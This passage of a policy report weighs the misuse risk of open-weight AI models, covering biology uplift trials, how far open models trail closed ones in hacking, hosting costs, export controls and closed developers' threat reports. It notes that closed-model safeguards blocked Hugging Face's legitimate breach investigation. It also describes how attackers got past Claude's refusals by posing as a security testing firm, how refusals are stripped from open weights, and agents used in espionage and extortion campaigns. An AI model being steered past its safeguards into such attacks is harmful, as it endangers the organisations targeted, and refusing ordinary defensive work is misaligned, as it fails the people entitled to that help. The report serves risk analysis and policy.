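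The contrast between the two studies is a reason to doubt that biology benchmark scores measure the danger to the public. A novice with a good model may answer a written question as well as an expert and still contaminate a cell culture. In the laboratory trial, more than half of each group managed the cell culture, but only about one person in 17 completed the sequence. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss was about as good as o3 at answering biology questions, but they ran no trials with people, so its scores probably overstate what a novice could have done with it in 2025.

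The participants used closed models, but the results are relevant to open weights because open models have since caught up with those models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025 that is newer than any the participants used.

### Why cyber and biology may give different answers

When a model attacks software, it can run its own code, see within seconds whether it worked and try again for a few dollars. Nearly all of the work happens on computers, so a better model can replace the person who used to do it. In biology, someone has to obtain materials and carry out procedures by hand, and a mistake may show up only after days or weeks. A better model gives better advice, but it doesn't improve the person's equipment, materials or dexterity.

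This affects how much release adds to the risk. Suppose that each of the 1,000 attackers in the worked example has a 0.01% chance of success without AI, and that the closed model's safeguards stop 95% of them from getting help:

| A model multiplies the chance of success by | Expected events, closed | Expected events, open | Effect of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.102 | 0.14 | 1.4 times the risk |
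| 2.62 | 0.108 | 0.262 | 2.4 times |
| 10 | 0.145 | 1.0 | 6.9 times |

The first two rows apply the central and upper figures from the laboratory trial to an entire attack, which is a crude assumption because the trial measured single tasks. The third row uses an invented figure for a field in which the model does most of the work, as GLM-5.3 did against Firefox. The safeguards are equally effective in every row, but opening the weights matters far more when the model helps a lot.

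A small increase in the chance of a biological attack can add more to expected harm than a large increase in the number of cyberattacks. A typical successful cyberattack steals money or data, and defenders can often repair the flaw within days, using the same models as the attackers. A single successful release of a dangerous virus could kill very many people, and a vaccine takes months at best.

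The biological figures are also more likely to be out of date, because they come from mid-2025 models. If Anthropic is right that the much newer Mythos 5.1 can meaningfully help non-experts, an equally capable open-weight model would belong in a lower row of the table than the laboratory trial suggests.

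## How long open-weight models trail closed ones

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. If open-weight models match every closed model within months, the closed models' safeguards delay misuse more than they prevent it. The lag's value to the public depends on how long it lasts and what defenders can do before it ends.

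### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as well as a given open-weight model on a test, then counting the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses this method with an index of general ability. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

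Hacking ability is more relevant to catastrophic misuse. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest call for ten years in the field. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The second is The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

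AISI therefore estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because AISI has few such networks. A model can also stall in a network because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

CAISI used item response theory, a method from exam scoring. It estimates the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the models together, so testers can place models that took different tests on one scale. GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6 in hacking and level overall with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Epoch AI combines about fifteen tests, which mostly measure skill at building exploits, into an index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on this index in October, between GPT-5.4 at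 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162, but they warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* describes a study that compared models by the length of hacking task they could complete half the time. Ten security professionals helped estimate how long each task would take a human expert. The study found that GLM-5 trailed closed models by 5.7 months.

The newest measurement is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from 8 December. The two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than The Last Ones, and neither completed the hardest. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that one network had real-time antivirus software on every machine. Kimi's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5, which dates from June. AISI concluded that the gap had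 broadly held while openly available models had become more capable.

| Open-weight model | Basis of comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months | 4o4-ai |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Several hacking benchmarks | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months | CAISI |
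| GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking benchmarks | 6–7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new simulated networks | About 5 months | AISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 2 months | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | General ability | Almost 6 months | Raschka |

The hacking figures agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Epoch's index includes AISI's short tasks and simulated networks, as well as ExploitBench, which CAISI also uses.

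### Why the figures differ

Some of the disagreement comes from analysts measuring the lag to different dates. Epoch measured to mid-October, well over a month after GLM-5.3's weights became public. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the first closed models to score above 160, came out in April, so GLM-5.3 was only four to five months behind when its weights were released in late August. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag likewise grew from 64 days to 93 by 3 December because no better open model had replaced it. An analyst estimating how long a closed model's safeguards delayed attackers should measure to the date the open model's weights were released.

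The starting date can also be uncertain. Mythos 5 is only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so the ability that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched may have existed in April. The lag is almost seven months if counted from then. Closed developers may also have had equally capable models before releasing any.

The choice of test matters as much. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, using 16 benchmarks from five fields, while AISI found it five months behind on short hacking tasks and further behind on the simulated network. A benchmark can't show a gap if every good model scores near the maximum. On one mathematics test CAISI ran, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%, but on PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) therefore warns against measuring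 every generation of models with one set of benchmarks.

PortBench is also private, so developers cannot train for it. Z.AI described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most, but CAISI found it significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that makes a wider comparison, also estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap, by almost a factor of two. Private tests can overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often use outside hosting companies, which may run an open model badly. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce two of Z.AI's published scores.

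For hacking, a risk estimate can reasonably assume that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind in general ability but about five months behind in AISI's network attacks.

### Why a past lag is a poor forecast

The lag has varied widely. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. This compares countries rather than open and closed models, but most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The trend also differs by field. AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag in general ability rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

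Closed models also improve in jumps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. AISI cautioned in July that its figures didn't predict whether open models would repeat that jump. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro made most or all of it within about seven months, but this is one case, and the next jump may depend on something harder to copy.

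The lag in a dangerous field depends partly on developers' choices. Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws. Moonshot announced that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking ability before release, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests and refused none of the tasks, so either the reduction was small or it affected other skills. Without the reduction, the measured lag might have been shorter. A developer could also stop publishing weights, and the lag would keep growing until another developer caught up.

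### How open-weight developers catch up

Published research is one reason the lag is short. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, but did not explain how it trained the model. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 130 days later by Raschka's count, with a paper describing a training method that any developer could use.

Recent gains have come mostly from post-training, the stage in which a developer trains a model on particular tasks after it has learned from vast amounts of text. Z.AI, quoted by noze, wrote that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Each company improved its model substantially in two to three months because it could skip the first stage of training. An open-weight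 model that is well behind in hacking may therefore catch up sooner than the time between entirely new models suggests.

A shortage of computing power, by contrast, lengthens the lag. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. But compute can't fully explain the lag, since Amazon has plenty of it and its model Ergo trailed by much longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro did.

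### The dispute over distillation

The most contested explanation is distillation, which means training a model on a closed model's answers. This can be much cheaper than working out how to build the same ability, but developers can't start until the closed model is available.

Anthropic and the White House have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said the resulting models lack the full performance of the originals and only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". If that is right, public benchmark scores make the lag look shorter than it is.

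Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, compared GLM-5.1 with Opus 4.6, the model from which Z.AI had allegedly distilled it. The ten test scenarios were based on security flaws that Lebovic's team had found and never made public, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6 but worse than two newer American models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Memorised answers can't explain its lead over Opus 4.6, although ten scenarios are a small sample. The result counts against the idea that a distilled model must be worse than its source in every field, but it is not evidence about whether Z.AI distilled Opus 4.6.

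Distillation may work less well for hacking than for ordinary programming, possibly because closed models often refuse or block hacking requests, which leaves few examples to train on. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this weakness could explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at building exploits. But a developer can also let its model practise on test systems without a teacher model, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

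None of this establishes how many months distillation takes off the lag between closed and open-weight models. If the reduction is large, offering a closed model to the public speeds up the arrival of an uncontrolled equivalent, and Anthropic's classifiers against distillation help delay attackers' access to one as well as protecting against commercial copying. The classifiers will hardly affect when attackers get an equal model if distillation shortens the lag by only a few months.

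### Project Glasswing and the head start

A developer with the most capable model can use its lead to strengthen defences before attackers get anything similar. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. It kept Mythos Preview from the public but gave selected organisations access and up to $100 million in usage credits to find and fix flaws in important software. About four and a half months later, anyone could download the open-weight model GLM-5.3.

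Defenders found many flaws in that time. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that models like Mythos Preview had done a year's worth of penetration testing in less than three weeks. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview on par with elite security researchers.

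It is less clear how much of this required Mythos Preview. Epoch points out that spending on the search rose sharply at the same time, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. The benefit of a head start may come as much from extra money and attention as from exclusive access to the model.

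In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) questions whether the head start was needed. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, because little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" is the right word for the expensive repairs ahead.

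One weakness of the comparison with GLM-5.3 is that defenders had already spent months using models of similar ability to fix flaws by the time its weights came out. One would expect a quiet September whether this head start had worked or had never been necessary. The disclosures in October don't settle the matter either, since a defender may have been the first to find a disclosed flaw.

If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by around five months, defenders get a new head start with each closed model. Whether they can use it depends on how fast repairs reach users. In the Firefox tests by Ament and colleagues, GLM-5.3 exploited the delay before repairs reached users. Many industrial controllers and medical devices get updates far more slowly than a browser, and some never get them.

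### Z.AI's two-week hold

Z.AI created a much shorter head start by withholding GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after it announced the model on 14 August. It gave security partners early access and offered to scan open-source projects' code for flaws, Axios reported.

Two weeks is long enough to repair some urgent flaws but not to install the repairs on most of the machines that need them. In the worked example with strong safeguards, the delay itself would prevent about 0.04 expected events. Organisations in Project Glasswing had had a similarly capable model since April, so the delay mainly helped defenders without such access. Some of them have had trouble getting help from closed models. Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after the safeguards on American models blocked its requests. If only a few large partners get early access, such defenders have to wait for the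 open release.

### Biology

A software developer who finds a flaw can fix it and send the repair to every user. Biological defence has no equivalent and depends instead on vaccines, drugs, disease surveillance and protective equipment. A capable model may speed up the design of a vaccine, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute it, and five months is a short time for any of this work.

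Screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA is the closest equivalent to a software patch. Once a company can recognise a dangerous sequence, it can refuse every later order for that sequence. Early access to a model could help the company test its screening. Screening won't stop an attacker who finds a supplier that doesn't screen or gets the material another way.

In the worked example, a model that stays closed for six months and then becomes open leads to 0.525 expected events in the year. If defenders use the closed months to halve attackers' chance of success, the total falls to 0.275. If they reduce it by only 5%, the total is 0.5. Even then, the delay still helps somewhat because attackers have no open model for half the year, but defenders are hardly better prepared when the model becomes open.

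The length of the lag in biology is also uncertain. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% in CAISI's tests and Mythos Preview 92.9%. But both scores are close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a gap to show, and the laboratory trial with novices gives reason to doubt that such scores measure practical help. The lag could be longer than in hacking if a developer filters dangerous biology out of its training data, or shorter if it trains heavily on science.

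## The cost of running the largest open-weight models

Anyone can download a leading open-weight model, but very few people own a computer that can run it. The worked example leaves out this limit and counts all 1,000 attackers as getting help as soon as the weights are open. The true number depends on what it costs to run the model and whether someone else will run it for the attacker.

### Size and memory

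The most capable open-weight model of late 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot published its weights on Hugging Face in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 and has the same number of weights, 2.8 trillion. Most of them are in 896 blocks called experts. The model uses only 16 experts for each token (the short piece of text it reads or writes in one step), so about 104 billion weights are active at a time, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. This design saves computation but not memory, because the model may use any of the experts for the next token.

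Moonshot also saved memory by training Kimi K3 to work with most of its weights stored at about four bits each. The files take up 1,561 gigabytes. Llama 3.1 405B has a seventh as many weights but takes up 810 gigabytes, because it uses 16 bits for each.

The first two and last two columns of figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. The memory column is calculated at four bits per weight. Actual files, such as Kimi's, are somewhat larger.

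| Model | Total weights | Active per token | Memory at four bits | General ability score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB | 341 | $1.54 |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 1,200 GB | 318 | $1.18 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 377 GB | 323 | $0.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 276 GB | 324 | $0.18 |
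| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 18 billion | 160 GB | 319 | $0.10 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 billion | 6 billion | 90 GB | 320 | $0.09 |

European developers publish very large models too. In October, the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

### Renting the hardware

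Kimi K3 needs about 50 times the 32 gigabytes of memory on a top gaming graphics chip. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips, which together have 2,304 gigabytes. Eight of the older B200 chips fall short by about 25 gigabytes, so a B200 setup needs 16.

The cloud company Runpod rents a machine with eight B300 GPUs for $71.92 an hour. It estimates that getting Kimi K3 running takes about an hour, mostly to download and load the weights. Renting the machine for 48 hours, the time limit in Epoch AI's Firefox tests, would cost about $3,450. The novice described by Clymer and colleagues, who has less than $30,000, could rent it for at most about 17 days.

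Kimi K3 can also run on older chips. On 28 July 2026, a day after Moonshot published the model's weights, another cloud company, Hyperstack, ran it on 32 H100 chips, which were not on the official list of supported hardware. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) lists a price of $64 an hour for spare capacity that the company can reclaim at any time. Both companies want to sell computing time, so they have a reason to make the job look easy, but their prices are real offers. At Hyperstack's hourly rate of $2 per chip, eight H100s, which have enough memory for a four-bit version of GLM-5.3, would cost $16 an hour.

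Full fine-tuning is much more expensive. A common method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because training stores several extra numbers for each one. For Kimi K3 that comes to about 45 terabytes, which takes 20 Runpod machines at a total of roughly $1,440 an hour. LoRA needs little more memory than running the model does, because it leaves the original weights fixed. An attacker who only wants to remove refusals therefore needs far less hardware than one who wants to teach a very large model new skills.

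### Buying access from a host

Most people who use a large open-weight model pay a hosting provider per token and share its hardware with other customers instead of renting a machine. Artificial Analysis lists 18 hosted versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro and 29 of GLM-5.3.

The UK AISI's July tests give an idea of what a cyberattack with open-weight models might cost. An attempt at The Last Ones, its simulated company network, could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one such attempt would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its own costs may have differed.

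These prices are per attempt, and most attempts fail. GLM-5.2 got only about a third of the way through the network on average, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. For $1,000, an attacker could buy 21 attempts with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but hundreds of attempts achieve little if the model always gets stuck at the same step. AISI also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

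Advice on biology costs even less than an automated attack because it takes far fewer tokens. Asking Kimi K3.1 Pro 1,000 questions at 10,000 tokens each would cost about $15.

### Are well-resourced attackers the main danger?

Tse and colleagues argue that the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models "is concentrated among well-resourced actors", because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. If they are right, an estimate for such a model should count far fewer than 1,000 attackers. Z.AI, which helped write the framework, would benefit if governments accepted this argument.

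The argument is sound for attackers who have to run the model themselves. Some will want to, because a hosting provider could record everything they ask. It is also sound for malicious fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI tried on gpt-oss. But most attackers can buy access from a host for a few dollars and, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, use an altered copy that a professional team has already published.

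Money still limits how much each attacker can do. Someone with $100 can make two attempts to break into a network with GLM-5.2, while a criminal group with $100,000 can make more than 2,000. High running costs may therefore reduce the number of attempts per attacker more than the number of attackers.

### Falling costs and smaller models

Any cost barrier also weakens over time. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

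Compression has helped less with the largest models. Kimi K3 already uses about four bits for most of its weights, and Runpod reports that even a version cut to about one bit per weight takes up 594 gigabytes. Such heavy compression usually makes a model less accurate. A post on Hugging Face, *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, proposes using second-hand servers with large amounts of ordinary memory instead of a chip cluster costing over $100,000. Ordinary memory is much slower than the memory on AI chips, which would greatly slow an attack that uses tens of millions of tokens.

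Smaller models are a more serious problem for the argument. Developers often distil them from larger models, and they can perform almost as well. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has less than a tenth as many weights as Qwen3.8 but scores slightly higher on Artificial Analysis' index. At four bits per weight, it would fit on four gaming chips. Epoch AI put the price of one such chip at under $2,500 in August 2025, so four would cost about $10,000. However, the index measures general ability, so a small model that matches a large one on it may still be worse at hacking. In one reported test, GLM-5.3-Flash built a working attack on Chrome, which suggests that smaller models keep at least some of the larger models' hacking skill.

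Estimates differ on how soon a single home computer will match the abilities of today's models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that one gaming chip could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier, though it warned that developers often tune small models to do well on particular benchmarks. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a 32-gigabyte gaming chip would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. That would be about two years after closed models reached the same general ability. Osman called the forecast conservative.

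The largest models have kept growing. In most months of 2026, the largest new Chinese open model had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights, according to a Hugging Face report described in TMTPost's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026). The newest abilities may therefore always need a data centre at first and become available in a smaller model a year or two later.

### Who can still intervene after release

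The companies that users go through to run the published weights keep some control. Tse and colleagues consider identity checks and monitoring by these companies the main options left after release.

| Point of control | What it can observe | What it can stop | How an attacker avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting provider | Prompts, answers and accounts | Single requests or whole accounts | Uses another host or rents a machine |
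| Cloud company renting out chips | Accounts, payments and the hardware in use | The rental | Uses another company or private hardware |
| Model repository | Uploads, and downloads by registered users | Further downloads from its site | Gets a copy saved elsewhere |
| Export-control authority | Licence applications and some trade in chips | Sales of chips and services to certain buyers | Uses chips or hosts the rules don't reach |

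Hosting providers have the most control, but few seem to use it to prevent hacking. None of the providers in Epoch AI's Firefox tests blocked the work, and at least one startup sells GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. Providers also compete for customers, so one that screens strictly may lose business to another.

A cloud company knows who is renting its chips but doesn't normally monitor what customers do with them. Renting eight B300s is also ordinary for a business that wants to test Kimi K3. Identity checks could still deter some attackers and help investigators after an attack.

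Repositories such as Hugging Face can remove altered copies, but they would have many to check. TMTPost counts more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. According to Tse and colleagues, a developer's restrictions on use often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version. A repository may also not know who has downloaded a model. Kimi K3, for example, can be downloaded from Hugging Face without an account, although Runpod advises its customers to log in because the download is faster.

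None of these companies can observe anyone who runs saved weights on private hardware. Those able to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro are mostly governments, large companies, universities and rich criminal groups, but many individuals can do it with a model that fits on four gaming chips.

### Export controls

Export controls require a government licence to supply certain goods or technology to foreigners. The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline was an export control. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the order affected every customer because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time. No company could obey such an order for weights that people have already downloaded. A US rule from January 2025 covered the weights of some closed models but exempted published weights.

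Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk from open weights if governments apply them at the right points, such as chips and cloud services. The American Action Forum, a US policy institute, notes that export controls have expanded to cover remote computing, which could otherwise let foreign customers use chips they aren't allowed to buy. These measures make it harder for some foreign groups to run Kimi K3 privately, but they don't affect an attacker who can lawfully rent the same chips. According to an article in Just Security, controls on open models would likewise do little about domestic misuse, and would require identity checks that end open access.

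Lawfare reports that the US government was also weighing trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions. Liability would probably lead many American hosts to screen requests or drop the models. An attacker could still use a foreign host, and American defenders who rely on these models would lose a convenient way to use them.

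### Counting the attackers

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 attackers in the worked example can run a very large model themselves, and that the other 950 need a host. The table gives the expected events per year when all attackers are equally able, and when the 50 are the skilled group from the earlier mix, with a 1% chance of success each against 0.05% for the rest:

| Who gets help from the open model | All equally able | The 50 are more skilled |
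|---|---|---|
| Only the 50 who can run it | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| The 50, and half of the others through hosts | 0.525 | 0.74 |
| All 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.975 |

If all attackers are equally skilled, the cost of hardware can reduce the risk as much as safeguards that stop 95% of them. The cost reduces risk much less if the people with money and equipment are also the most skilled. In that case, strong safeguards on a closed model lowered the total risk to 0.27, and releasing the weights would nearly double it even if only those people could use the open model.

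For hacking in late 2026, the last row is the most realistic, since many hosts sell capable models cheaply and the work seldom triggers a refusal. The middle row may be closer for biology if hosts screen for dangerous questions, which are easier to recognise than a request to test software. The first row would apply only if hosts everywhere refused to serve the model or screened it as strictly as the best closed developers do, and only until a smaller model with the same abilities could run on hardware the other 950 can afford.

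## Misuse detected by closed-model developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish threat reports about people they have caught misusing their models. These reports describe real attackers, unlike red-team tests, which measure what hired experts can get past a developer's safeguards. Threat reports are the best evidence of how access control works in practice, although developers can report only the misuse they find.

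### From a warning sign to a published report

An investigation can begin with an automated alert or an outside tip. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, has examples of both. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Because the work was to take place at a military research institute, Anthropic's investigators looked further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve. In another case, researchers who track Russia's Wagner Group told Anthropic about an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

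Investigators then look for the same operator's other accounts, ban them and use what they learn to improve the classifiers. They may also warn other people. Anthropic told governments and other AI companies about the virus research platform, and it contacted victims after banning a group of extortionists. Developers may publish a case months later, and Anthropic often withholds names.

### The extortion and espionage cases of 2025

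In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a hacker had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacks took place in July, and the victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Instead of encrypting the data, as ransomware gangs usually do, the hacker threatened to publish it. The Japan Times (2025) reported demands of between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency. Particle.news' *Anthropic Details AI-Driven Extortion Spree as It Tightens Safeguards on Claude* reported that Claude also analysed the victims' stolen financial records to help set the amounts. Anthropic banned the accounts after the hacker had taken the data.

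The second case, which Anthropic made public in November 2025, involved a group it believed was working for the Chinese state. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Claude did 80–90% of the work without human help. The attackers got past Claude's refusals by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences.

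*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains how the group managed this. It connected Claude Code to ordinary, freely available hacking tools, so that the model could run them, read the results and choose the next step. The group used 30 known attack techniques, no more than some low-risk users did, but it stood out because Claude linked them into a complete attack. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries before Anthropic stopped it.

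### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's September report describes many more operations. The following are among the most important:

| Operator | Scale | How far the operation got |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Stole hundreds of gigabytes of data |
| Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Many companies, including a software provider with about 200 affected customers | Stole data and demanded payment |
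| Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 organisations | Took personal data and found unknown flaws in a major security product |
| A lone French-speaking activist | 42 targets, including political parties and media | Got inside at least 14 |
| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Three rocket and missile programmes | Test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success |
| French advertising company | About 70 fake news websites with 8,913 articles | Had attracted almost no real readers |

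The Russian-speaking group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite any that was detected until it passed. Getting around a new detection rule normally takes an attacker time and money, but this system let the group do it with little of either.

Anthropic stopped the fake news network early, but it stopped the hackers only after they had stolen data, partly because they moved quickly. In one attack, the ShinyHunters affiliates went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, they took about three hours to turn a stolen login token into full control of a company's cloud systems. Monitoring that takes days to identify an attacker can't prevent a theft that fast, though it can prevent the next one. It has a better chance of stopping a weapons project that takes months and requires repeated help.

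A ban also can't undo help the model has already given. The engineers in Yemen had built simulation software that works without Claude. A consultant in Mali had used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so banning the account did not affect it.

None of these operations came close to catastrophic misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) deals mainly with scams and covert influence operations. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm, and doesn't treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. The reports therefore provide good evidence about how attackers get and keep access, but very little about how often anyone attempts a catastrophic attack.

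### How many accounts developers ban

Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), then 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Banned users filed 52,000 appeals in that last period, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans.

These totals are not counts of attackers, because they include people who broke other rules, such as the ban on using Claude from unsupported countries, and because one operator can have thousands of accounts. The latest total also explicitly covers breaches of the terms of service and regional rules, which the earlier pages don't mention, so some of the increase may come from counting more types of violations.

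Guru and colleagues studied a much smaller group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the total number of bans for hacking was higher. They scored each account from 0 to 100 based on how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

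Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise. They also found more users asking for help inside networks they had already broken into, which suggests the misuse itself became more serious. The score measures how concerning an account is, not whether an attack will succeed, so it can't replace the chance of success in a risk estimate.

### Why attackers used closed models

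Attackers could have avoided the developers' monitoring by running an open-weight model, but many went to considerable trouble to use closed ones. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days trying to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. Others buy stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer to a developer's interface. Google's threat report *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes software that attackers use to register premium accounts automatically.

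Attackers most likely used closed models because they were better. Security Affairs' *Google*, a news article on Google's findings, adds that most attackers can't build models of their own. It cites Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a private AI for criminals but which ran on existing commercial and open-source tools. Convenience may also have mattered, since closed models need no special hardware and work well with programming tools such as Claude Code.

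Keeping a model's weights private therefore doesn't prevent all misuse, and an estimate that counts only released or stolen weights would miss all of these cases. But attackers didn't always need the newest model. If CAISI is right that GLM-5.2 was level with Claude Opus 4.6, open-weight developers have since matched the hacking ability of the models used in the 2025 campaigns. A group could probably repeat the espionage campaign today with downloaded weights.

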